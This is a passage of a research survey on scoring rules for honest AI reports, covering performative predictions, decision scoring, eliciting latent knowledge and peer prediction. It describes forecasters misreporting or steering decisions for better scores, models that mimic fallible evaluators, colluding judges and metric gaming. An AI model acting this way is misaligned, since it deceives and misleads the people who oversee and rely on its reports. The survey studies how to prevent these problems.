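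But matching serves an individual user poorly. If 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them, but one that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time satisfies only 58%. Random draws from an honest distribution were likewise correct less often than the mode. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also warns that mirroring a population may amplify its biases. Xiao and colleagues want matching only where no single answer is correct. Halpern and colleagues say that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population.

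A model can also match the overall distribution while being wrong about particular groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50/50 split. Checking each group separately would expose the error, but surveys often include too few people from each group for precise estimates.

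A model can instead report the shares, explaining both responses and adding that about 70% of people prefer A, so every user sees the minority view and its size. A proper score can grade that number directly against people's choices. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) shows that some of this is possible without training on opinion data. It has a model write personas and their perspectives, then uses these to predict the distribution of people's opinions. On two benchmarks, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 8% to 26% lower than with an earlier method that combines several language models. For questions about what people think, reporting seems the better choice because it keeps the whole distribution and doesn't leave each user's answer to chance.

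Reporting the distribution of preferences doesn't settle which story to write or which action to take, however. Those who favor acting on an aggregate argue that the model must often do one thing, and that developers should openly choose the rule for combining preferences. Ordinary RLHF already has such a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as hidden voting rules, and the usual loss behaves like a Borda count, which ranks each response by its average win rate against the others.

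Few developers choose this rule deliberately, and it can rank one response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average share across its two matchups is 70% while A's is 60%, and the reward model ranks B first. If C were not an option, A would win. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) similarly finds that adding near-copies of a response can distort what standard RLHF learns.

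Another voting rule, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that, on average, at least half of users would prefer to any rival. It can handle cyclic preferences, but if 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, it always gives A.

Offering several responses and letting the user choose reduces the need to aggregate users' preferences. If the model draws two independent responses in the 70/30 population, the fraction of satisfied users is a version of the Brier score. The best policy therefore matches the population's shares, giving A 70% of the time on each draw, and satisfies 79% of users. With three draws, the best policy gives A only 60% of the time on each draw.

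*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) proves that some policy, when sampled k times, has at least a k/(k + 1) probability of beating any rival that offers one response, and that no method can guarantee more in general. With four responses, the guarantee is 80%. Repeated samples from a Nash policy can't guarantee meaningfully more than 50%, because they may all be the same. The best policy depends on k and need not match the share of people who prefer each response, so the result supports keeping minority responses available, but not reproducing their exact frequency. The result also assumes that users will read several responses and pick the one they prefer, which is realistic for a short piece of writing but not for an agent that has to act on its own.

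## Predictions that change the outcome or guide a decision

Proper scoring rules assume that the report does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work also relies on it. The assumption fails when people's response to a forecast changes the outcome, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions.

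### A false report that scores better

Suppose a well-known forecaster announces the probability q that a fundraising campaign will reach its goal, and people give more readily to campaigns they expect to succeed. Let f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q be the true probability of success after the announcement.

A report q is self-consistent if it is still correct after the announcement, so that f(q) = q. Here the only self-consistent report is 0.6. As before, the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome, f(q)(1 − f(q)), plus the squared gap between the report and the true probability, (q − f(q))².

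| Report | True probability | Variance | Squared gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | **0.20** |

The total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1q, so the forecaster does best by reporting that success is certain, even though the campaign then still fails 20% of the time. Compared with the self-consistent report, claiming certainty adds 0.04 for the gap between the report and the true probability, but reduces the variance by 0.08. When a forecast can't affect the outcome, the forecaster can't change the variance, so only the gap matters.

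The log score has the same flaw, though the error is smaller. Its best report is about 0.82, which makes the true probability 0.71.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper score avoids this problem. For any such score and any report p* that gives every outcome some probability, they construct a case where p* is the only self-consistent report but another report scores higher.

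The construction starts from a world in which the true distribution always equals the report. The expected score of a report q is then G(q), the convex function behind the score. Because G is strictly convex, some other report has a higher expected score than p*. The construction then shifts the true distribution slightly from the report toward p*. This makes p* the only self-consistent report, but a small enough shift changes the expected scores so little that the other report still scores higher.

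Such cases are also typical. With two outcomes, setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that the best report, if it is not 0 or 1, satisfies

q − f(q) = f′(q) · G′(q)/G″(q).

The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the report has no influence at that point or G′(q) = 0. For the Brier and log scores, the second condition means a report of 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the error is nonzero with probability 1.

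The formula also gives an upper limit on the error. Let L be the largest slope of f, which measures the forecaster's influence. With two outcomes, the error is at most 0.5L under the Brier score and about 0.22L under the log score. If L is below 1, there is only one self-consistent report, and the best report differs from it by at most the error limit divided by 1 − L. In the fundraising example L is 0.5, so this difference is at most 0.5 under the Brier score and 0.22 under the log score. The actual differences are 0.4 and 0.22. If L were only 0.2 and the self-consistent report were still 0.6, the best report under the Brier score would be about 0.63.

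With two outcomes, a designer who knows L can make the error as small as desired by choosing G so that G′/G″ is small everywhere. For example, if G′(q) = exp(Kq), the ratio is always 1/K, so with L = 0.5, setting K = 50 keeps the error below about 0.01. But the score then puts about 72 billion times as much weight on a threshold of 75% as on one of 25%, so it hardly penalises errors about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

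They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the best report and the true distribution averaged 0.10. For comparison, two distributions that each assign probability 1 to a different outcome are 1.41 apart.

### Which training procedures lead to self-consistent reports

These results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence on the outcome when choosing the highest-scoring report. Ordinary supervised training instead adjusts the model to score better on the observed outcome, without accounting for how the report affected that outcome.

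In the fundraising example, when the model reports 0.5, the fundraiser succeeds 55% of the time, so training pushes the report up. When it reports 1, the fundraiser succeeds 80% of the time, so training pushes the report down. Training leaves the report unchanged only at 0.6. If developers instead retrain the model fully on new outcomes each time, its reports go from 0.5 to 0.55 to 0.575 and on towards 0.6. Such retraining always converges when L is below 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove related results for prediction markets, where equilibrium forecasts are close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight.

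Policy gradient methods reintroduce the problem. Reports of 1 have a lower average squared error than reports of 0.6, so the policy moves towards 1. Choosing training settings by a model's total score can have the same effect. The reinforcement-learning methods in earlier sections are therefore vulnerable if the model's forecasts affect the outcomes used to score them.

Training on past events avoids this incentive, because a new forecast can't change an old outcome. But Hudson (2025) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might still generalise badly when its forecasts can influence outcomes in deployment. For example, a model that has learned to search for high-scoring reports could start to take that influence into account.

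### When several reports are self-consistent

Self-consistency makes a forecast accurate but doesn't make its effects good. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability q of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so an accurate forecaster could publish a forecast that makes a run unlikely or one that makes it very likely.

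Reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, which is better than the score for 60%. In general, a strictly proper score favours extreme self-consistent reports, regardless of how they affect people. If the forecaster can choose any report, self-consistent or not, the best one under the Brier score is a 100% chance of a run. That report makes the true probability about 95%, for an expected squared error of 0.054. The best low report is about 3%, which makes the true probability 8%, for an expected squared error of 0.078.

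Repeated retraining has no such bias, but its result depends on the starting point. A model ends up at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider repeated retraining safer than optimising the choice of report, and suggest using models trained this way where the only self-consistent report is a desirable one.

### Forecasting the result of each action

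Sometimes no report is self-consistent. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care and is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%, which denies these patients the care they need.

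The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. The correct answers are then 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and announcing them doesn't change either number. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works whenever a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, and the decision and outcome have no hidden common cause.

But the hospital observes the outcome of only one decision per patient. This is a milder problem than never learning the right answer at all, yet it gives the forecaster an opportunity to steer the decision:

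| Forecast without care | Forecast with care | Hospital's decision | Expected squared error of the scored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Extra care | 0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | No extra care | **0.09** |

The false forecast in the second row makes extra care look harmful, so the hospital withholds the care and never tests the forecast. The forecaster then earns a better score on the more predictable outcome. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that this problem always arises with a single forecaster if the principal (the person making the decision) always takes the action that looks best and the score treats all outcomes alike.

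One remedy is to give every action a nonzero probability of being chosen and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Each action's forecast then counts equally on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. However, a hospital using this method would have to withhold care from some patients at random.

### Paying for the result of the decision

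Another remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action to a principal and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, then pays the expert based on the prediction and the actual outcome. A decision scoring rule is proper if the expert does best by recommending the action with the highest expected utility for the principal and predicting its outcome honestly.

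Apart from special cases, a scoring rule that gets an expert to recommend the best action can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the outcome distribution, its expected utility. Suppose two actions have equal expected utility but one has a more predictable outcome. If an honest expert earned more from the predictable action, they would still recommend it when its expected utility was slightly lower. The honest expert's expected payment must therefore depend only on expected utility.

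The graph of the honest expert's payment is therefore flat across all distributions with the same expected utility. As in the construction of proper scores, the payment for a fixed report is a plane that touches this graph and never rises above it. A plane that touches the flat part at an interior point must lie along all of it, so reporting the wrong distribution does not lower the expert's payment as long as its expected utility is right.

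Let m be the reported expected utility and u the utility that the principal actually obtains. In the basic case, the proper rules are

score = F(m) + F′(m) · (u − m),

where F is convex and never decreases. This is the construction from the second section, with expected utility in place of the distribution and the added condition that the slope F′(m) can't be negative.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret F′(m) as a number of shares in the principal's project. Suppose the hospital counts survival as 1 and death as 0, and sells shares at every price from 0 to 1, each paying 1 if the patient survives. An expert who expects an 80% chance of survival buys every share priced below 0.8, which reveals that belief. Owning the shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend the better treatment, because the expected profit is 0.32 with extra care and 0.005 without it.

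This pricing corresponds to F(m) = m²/2, which gives a score of mu − m²/2. Doubling this score and setting u to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives exactly the RLCR reward for an answer with a stated confidence, where the decision is which answer to give. A reward that lets the model score higher by deliberately answering wrong violates the condition on F′, because it gives the model a negative number of shares in its own success. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that a mechanism with several experts must not let any of them profit from the project's failure.

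Boeken and colleagues propose adding a small, strictly proper score to the utility payment to also reward accuracy about the rest of the distribution. But for any fixed weight on that score, an expert who considers two actions almost equally good may still recommend the more predictable one.

### Competing forecasters

Utility payments require the principal to measure how good the outcome was. Hudson argues that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes could change the principal's values or ability to report them. Hudson instead proposes asking two forecasters about every action and giving each one

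the proper score of its own forecast − the proper score of the other's forecast.

Only the forecasts for the chosen action are scored. The two forecasters' scores add up to zero, so a more predictable outcome, which would otherwise help both equally, benefits neither. If the forecasters disagree about an action, the principal uses the more favourable forecast.

If both forecasters in the hospital example are honest, the patient gets extra care and each forecaster expects to score zero. If one falsely says that extra care leads to a 95% chance of death, the hospital believes the other's forecast of 20% and provides the care, and the liar expects to lose by 0.56 in squared error. If both lie, the hospital withholds care and both expect to score zero. But either could then switch to the honest forecast, which would cause the hospital to provide care, and expect to win by 0.56. In an equilibrium,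 neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, so both lying is not an equilibrium.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and both forecasters are honest about it. They also have no incentive to lie about the other actions. Among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so Hudson concludes that these incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

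In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models to predict outcomes, using training that accounted for how their forecasts changed the principal's choice. With an ordinary score, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions but much less accurate across all actions, and the principal's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising. Zero-sum training also reversed a model's already learned steering of the principal's choice.

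### Assumptions and objections

The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and always says 50%, so its squared error is always 0.25. The first then expects to win by 0.09 if the patient gets extra care and by 0.16 otherwise, so it again has a reason to steer the hospital away from care. Hudson shows that averaging the two forecasts is also valid when both forecasters know the truth. But if the hospital averages them here, the first forecaster can succeed by claiming a 95% chance of death with care, which makes the averages 72.5% with care and 70% without it.

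Hudson's blog post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* discusses this problem. One possible solution is to use two copies of the same model, which should have the same beliefs. This works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy assumes the other will always match its report, it expects a score of zero for every forecast and has no incentive to be honest. Hudson searched for a long time for a rule that works when forecasters have different private information, and doubts that one exists.

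In a simpler design, one forecaster recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility, while another predicts its outcome and receives a proper score. This works even when the forecasters have different beliefs, but the principal again has to measure utility, whereas zero-sum scoring only requires comparing forecasts.

Other objections came up in the discussion of Hudson's post:

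- A forecaster that can do more than make forecasts could still manipulate the outcome. If everyone expects Bob to win an election, it could predict that Alice will win and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson replies that a predictive model's only action, by default, is to make predictions.
- Pretraining data contain no cases where the model's forecast changes the outcome, so they may not teach the right behaviour. Hudson suggests adding simulated decisions to training, but acknowledges that a model might learn to avoid steering only in those simulations.

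The actions must also be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to choose for lunch, a forecast can still influence which dish they order. A list of every possible meal is long, but Hudson shows that repeatedly comparing two halves of it finds the best option in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with its length.

Zero-sum scores can also help when the principal wants an ordinary forecast rather than one for each action. If the principal publishes one forecaster's report and hides the other's until the outcome is known, both forecasters will settle on a self-consistent report when one exists, and neither will prefer one such report over another. In the bank example, however, the published forecast could still be a 90% chance of a run.

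Even honest forecasts can mislead if they group outcomes badly. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. A minor failure has a utility of 5 and a major failure has a utility of 0, and the old software has a higher expected utility than the new, 7.6 against 7.45. If the forecast combines the two kinds of failure and the company assumes they are equally likely, the new software appears better, with 7.8 against 7.1.

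Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably lead a single forecaster to choose the simplest grouping that preserves the right decision. With two forecasters, the first can propose a grouping and the second can split it. If the split changes the decision, the second wins and the first loses. The first forecaster therefore does best by proposing the simplest grouping that leads to a decision no further detail would change. This addresses which details the company needs to see, but it still assumes that both forecasters have the same beliefs.

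## Questions whose true answer is never observed

A scoring rule needs an observed outcome. People can check whether it rained after a forecast, but they may never learn whether a long argument is sound or a historical claim is true. In such cases, developers usually ask a human judge or another model to decide, and score the report against that verdict. A strictly proper score then elicits the probability that the judge will accept the claim, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true.

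### Forecasting a fallible judge

Suppose a judge gets 20% of claims wrong at random, whether they are true or false, and a model is certain that a claim is true. The judge will accept the claim with probability 0.8, so the model does best by reporting 0.8. Under the Brier score that report earns 0.68 on average, while the honest report of 1 earns 0.60. A model that gives the claim probability p does best by reporting

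q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Someone who knows the error rate can recover the belief as p = (q − 0.2)/0.6. A designer can also correct the score itself. If the judge errs with probability e and gives verdict v, the corrected score is

[(1 − e) · S(q, v) − e · S(q, opposite of v)] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over the judge's errors, this equals the score the true answer would have given, so honesty is optimal again. In the example, a report of certainty now scores 1.67 if the judge accepts the claim and −1.67 otherwise. Its average score is 1, compared with 0.92 for a report of 0.8.

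Both corrections fail at an error rate of 50%, because the verdict then carries no information, and near that rate they are very sensitive to small errors. At 40%, a one-point error in q becomes a five-point error in p. If the judge accepts a share a of true claims and a share b of false ones, the formula becomes p = (q − b)/(a − b), and the designer has to know both rates. Estimating them requires some claims with known answers, and the rates must also hold for claims nobody can check.

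The corrections also assume that the model can't predict which claims the judge will get wrong. Suppose the judge believes popular misconceptions that make its verdict wrong on 20% of claims. A model that can predict these errors does best by reporting 0 for a true claim that contradicts a misconception and 1 for other true claims. The correction would turn these reports into probabilities of −33% and 133%. If the errors were random, no calibrated report could fall outside the range from 20% to 80%, so reports outside it suggest that the judge's errors are predictable, but they don't show which verdicts are wrong.

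Random errors do less harm when the model only has to answer yes or no. In the first example, q is above 50% exactly when p is, so a model rewarded for matching the verdict still gives the answer it considers more likely. Predictable errors can lead it to give the answer it considers less likely.

### The impossibility result for latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". The aim is to train a capable model to report what it believes, even about facts its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem by describing the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what causes what and what information the model has when it answers. In the paper's example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and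 must say whether the sun was shining. No instrument records sunshine, so the reward can't depend on it directly.

They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the model considers most likely. Honesty here means reporting the mode, not a whole distribution.

If developers could check every answer, rewarding correct ones would make honesty optimal, because the variables are discrete and accuracy elicits their mode. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to settle a question, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The difficulty comes from evaluators who can be wrong. A model might learn to be an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. The paper proves two results about this:

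- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between models that do equally well in training.

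The judge with misconceptions illustrates the first result. For the second, suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. On these examples, a model that predicts whether the code works gives the same answers and gets the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. They differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data include no such code. Asking for probabilities wouldn't help, because both would get the same score under any scoring rule.

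The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training might produce a simulator, so honesty is not guaranteed, but it does not show how likely a simulator is. Every learner faces a similar ambiguity beyond its training data. Friedl and colleagues point out that a payment scheme only has to reward honesty in the situation where it applies, whereas developers want a model to stay honest in later conversations that nobody scores.

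The theorems leave several ways to get honest answers. The evaluator may be reliable in every situation where people will use the model. Better instruments can make evaluators more reliable, as when a telescope let Johann Galle see Neptune in 1846, after astronomers had inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus. The evaluator's errors may also be ones the model cannot predict. Finally, the training method may use evidence other than the model's answers, so that it no longer scores the two kinds of model equally. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

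The result about learnable mistakes assumes that the answer affects nothing except the reward, so it does not cover self-fulfilling forecasts. The whole framework also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

### Scoring reports against one another

Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another person's report. The original method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, grades each report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer (summarised in *Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

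Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, assess claims of which half are true. Each reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The method then works as follows:

1. Ana reads a claim and concludes that it is true. Ben will reach the same conclusion with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.
2. Ana reports "true" or "false". The mechanism converts "true" into a 68% forecast that Ben will report "true", and "false" into a 32% forecast.
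3. Ben reports, and the Brier score grades Ana's forecast against Ben's report.

If Ben is honest, Ana expects 0.56 for an honest report and 0.31 for a lie. The same holds for Ben, so honesty is an equilibrium. Nobody needs to know whether the claim is true, but the mechanism requires the 68% figure, and both judges must share the beliefs behind it. Ana's conclusion must also carry information about Ben's, or she gains nothing by reporting honestly.

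Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is reporting "true" every time without reading the claim. If both judges do this, each scores 0.80, more than they would get by being honest.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a later mechanism that removes this reward for constant reports. The judges assess many claims, which the mechanism splits into two batches. Suppose each batch has 50 claims and the counts match the probabilities exactly. Both judges report "true" on 17 claims and both report "false" on 17. Only Ana reports "true" on 8 claims, and only Ben does on the other 8. For each batch, the mechanism computes the determinant of the table of counts, which is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts, or 17 × 17 − 8 × 8 = 225. Ana's payment is the product of the two batches'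 determinants.

| What both judges do | Average Brier score | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.56 | 50,625 |
| Always report "true" | 0.80 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of their conclusion | 0.56 | 50,625 |
| Report "true" whenever the claim is long (half are) | 0.80 | 390,625 |

If Ana reverses 10% of her reports at random, the determinant falls to 180 and the payment to 32,400. If she reverses all of them, the payment is the same as for honest reports, because two negative determinants have a positive product. A designer would need other information to tell which label means "true".

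Chen and colleagues show that no strategy scores higher on average than honesty, whatever the other judges do. The result assumes that all questions come from the same distribution, that each judge uses one strategy for all of them, and that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. The proof also applies only to strategies that transform a judge's own conclusion. It doesn't cover the last row of the table, where the judges ignore their conclusions, report a feature that both can see, and score almost eight times as much as they would by being honest.

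Language models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes, and the mechanism rewards them for agreeing on a mistake as much as for agreeing on the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that the models' errors are independent because each model processes the question separately, but models can still share errors they learned in training.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) also notes that, under mechanisms of this type, an honest judge can get a negative payment by chance, while a constant report always gets zero. A judge who dislikes risk might therefore prefer the constant report. This matters less when training maximises the average reward.

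### Experiments with language models

Chen and colleagues had three models of about 7 billion parameters judge answers to multiple-choice questions. Over ten rounds, the judges shifted their probabilities of accepting each answer towards whatever earned higher determinant scores, while the models' parameters stayed the same.

| Accuracy | Judges' majority vote before | Best single judge before | Majority vote after |
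|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 84.2% | 90.4% | **91.8%** |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 70.7% | 82.9% | **87.0%** |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.8% | 62.7% | **70.7%** |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 9.2% | 17.4% | **22.5%** |

On MMLU the final vote was 8 points more accurate than the best single judge, so the weaker judges did more than copy the strongest one. On GPQA its accuracy was still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. None of the comparison methods rewarded the same judges for simply agreeing with one another, so the results don't show how much the determinant contributed.

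*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to long written answers. A separate model, called the expert, computes the log probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase. If its answer makes the first one a hundred times more likely, it scores ln 100, or about 4.6. A stock answer that everyone gives scores zero, because the expert can already predict it.

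If everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honest answering is provably an equilibrium of the mechanism, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward. With different priors, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts. The theorems don't cover collusion.

To test the method in training, Llama-3.1-8B was first trained to deceive on 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

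They also measured the correlation between scores and correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | **0.10** | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | **0.19** | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | **0.19** |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | **0.24** |

Peer prediction did better with small experts, and direct rating did better with large judges. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert must rely on the answer it reads, whereas a strong one can work out the solution alone. That would explain why strong experts' scores are less informative, but not why their correlations are negative. The largest judge produced the best result overall, so these figures support peer prediction mainly where no strong enough judge exists.

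The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematics topics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When two or more of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured honest answers when two participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results with three.

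Some mechanisms need only a yes-or-no judgement from the model that does the scoring. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask a model whether two texts, such as two summaries, describe the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs it recognises plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. They compared this with asking the same model, GPT-4o-mini, which text is better. Across ten datasets, the same-source question separated pairs of faithful responses from pairs with one faulty response 73% of the time, where 50% is chance. Asking which text is better reached 66%, even though the model was also given reference material.

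Robertson and Koyejo then altered the texts in one dataset, for example by changing the case of every fifth letter. The same-source method still separated 71% to 76% of pairs, compared with 54% to 67% for the judge. They didn't test responses that add source details only to increase the overlap, and their theory doesn't cover such responses. Adding details for this purpose exploits the same weakness as reporting the length of a claim.

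### Scoring free text against an expert's text

Sometimes a trusted answer exists, but only as text. In a university course, for instance, students may review each other's homework while the instructor reviews a sample of the same submissions. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) grades the students' reviews by reducing text to claims that a scoring rule can handle. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, describe the steps:

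1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of all submissions for an assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case of the proof is wrong".
2. For each point, the model determines whether the instructor's review of a particular submission agrees with it.
3. The model does the same for the student's review, which may agree, disagree or not mention the point. The method treats silence as a report of the base rate, the share of submissions for which the instructor agrees with the point.
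4. A proper score grades each point, and the student's total combines the results.

Suppose the instructor finds a wrong base case in 20% of submissions. One of the scores that ElicitationGPT uses gives:

| Student's review | Instructor finds the base case wrong | Instructor finds it right |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the base case wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calls the base case right | 0 | 0.625 |

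A student who hasn't read the homework expects a score of 0.5 whichever of the three reviews they write, so guessing gains nothing. If students were simply rewarded for agreeing with the instructor, that student could praise every base case and be right 80% of the time. A student who has read the proof and thinks the base case is 60% likely to be wrong expects 0.75 for saying it is wrong and 0.25 for saying the opposite.

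This score is proper but not strictly proper, because a student who is 60% sure and one who is 99% sure should write the same thing. Lu and colleagues chose a three-way report because the reviews in their data either took a clear position on a point or didn't mention it. A score with more levels could reward a phrase like "probably wrong", if the language model could reliably turn it into a probability.

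Propriety is also relative to the instructor's opinion, so a student who notices an error that the instructor tends to miss does best by predicting that opinion. A correct remark about something not on the list receives no credit. The method remains proper if the language model reverses the meaning of a student's statement less than half the time and reads the instructor's reviews correctly. Whatever errors the model makes in reading the student's review, a student with no information can't do better than saying "I don't know".

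A proper score need not resemble the grade that an instructor would give. Lu and colleagues therefore search among proper scores for the one closest to the instructor's grades. Each point on the list has six adjustable numbers, one for each cell in a table like the one above, and the search keeps only combinations that leave honesty optimal. They tested this on 516 student reviews from two algorithms courses:

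| Method | Correlation with instructor's grades | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT, average over points | 0.29 | Yes |
| Language model as a judge | 0.55 | No |
| Aligned scoring rule | **0.72** | Yes |

The aligned rule's advantage may come partly from overfitting. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, the method fits six numbers per point, and the paper's main text mentions no separate test set.

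A score that agrees closely with human graders can still be easy to exploit. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested changes that add no information to a text, such as rephrasing it, adding filler or making its opinions more extreme. Scores from four language-model judges had correlations of 0.46 to 0.63 with human ratings on two sets of student reviews, but the changes significantly raised those scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.

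The most robust alternative in the comparison builds on Robertson and Koyejo's method. It splits a reference text into statements and asks a model whether the response supports each one. It then subtracts the support for statements from an unrelated reference, so generic text gains little. None of the 30 tests raised its score, but its correlations with human ratings on the two sets were only 0.20 and 0.47. The robustness came from the method rather than the model, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was fooled in 20 tests when it judged directly and in none when it was used in this method. But Xu and colleagues used a fixed list of changes, and a model trained against the score could find others.
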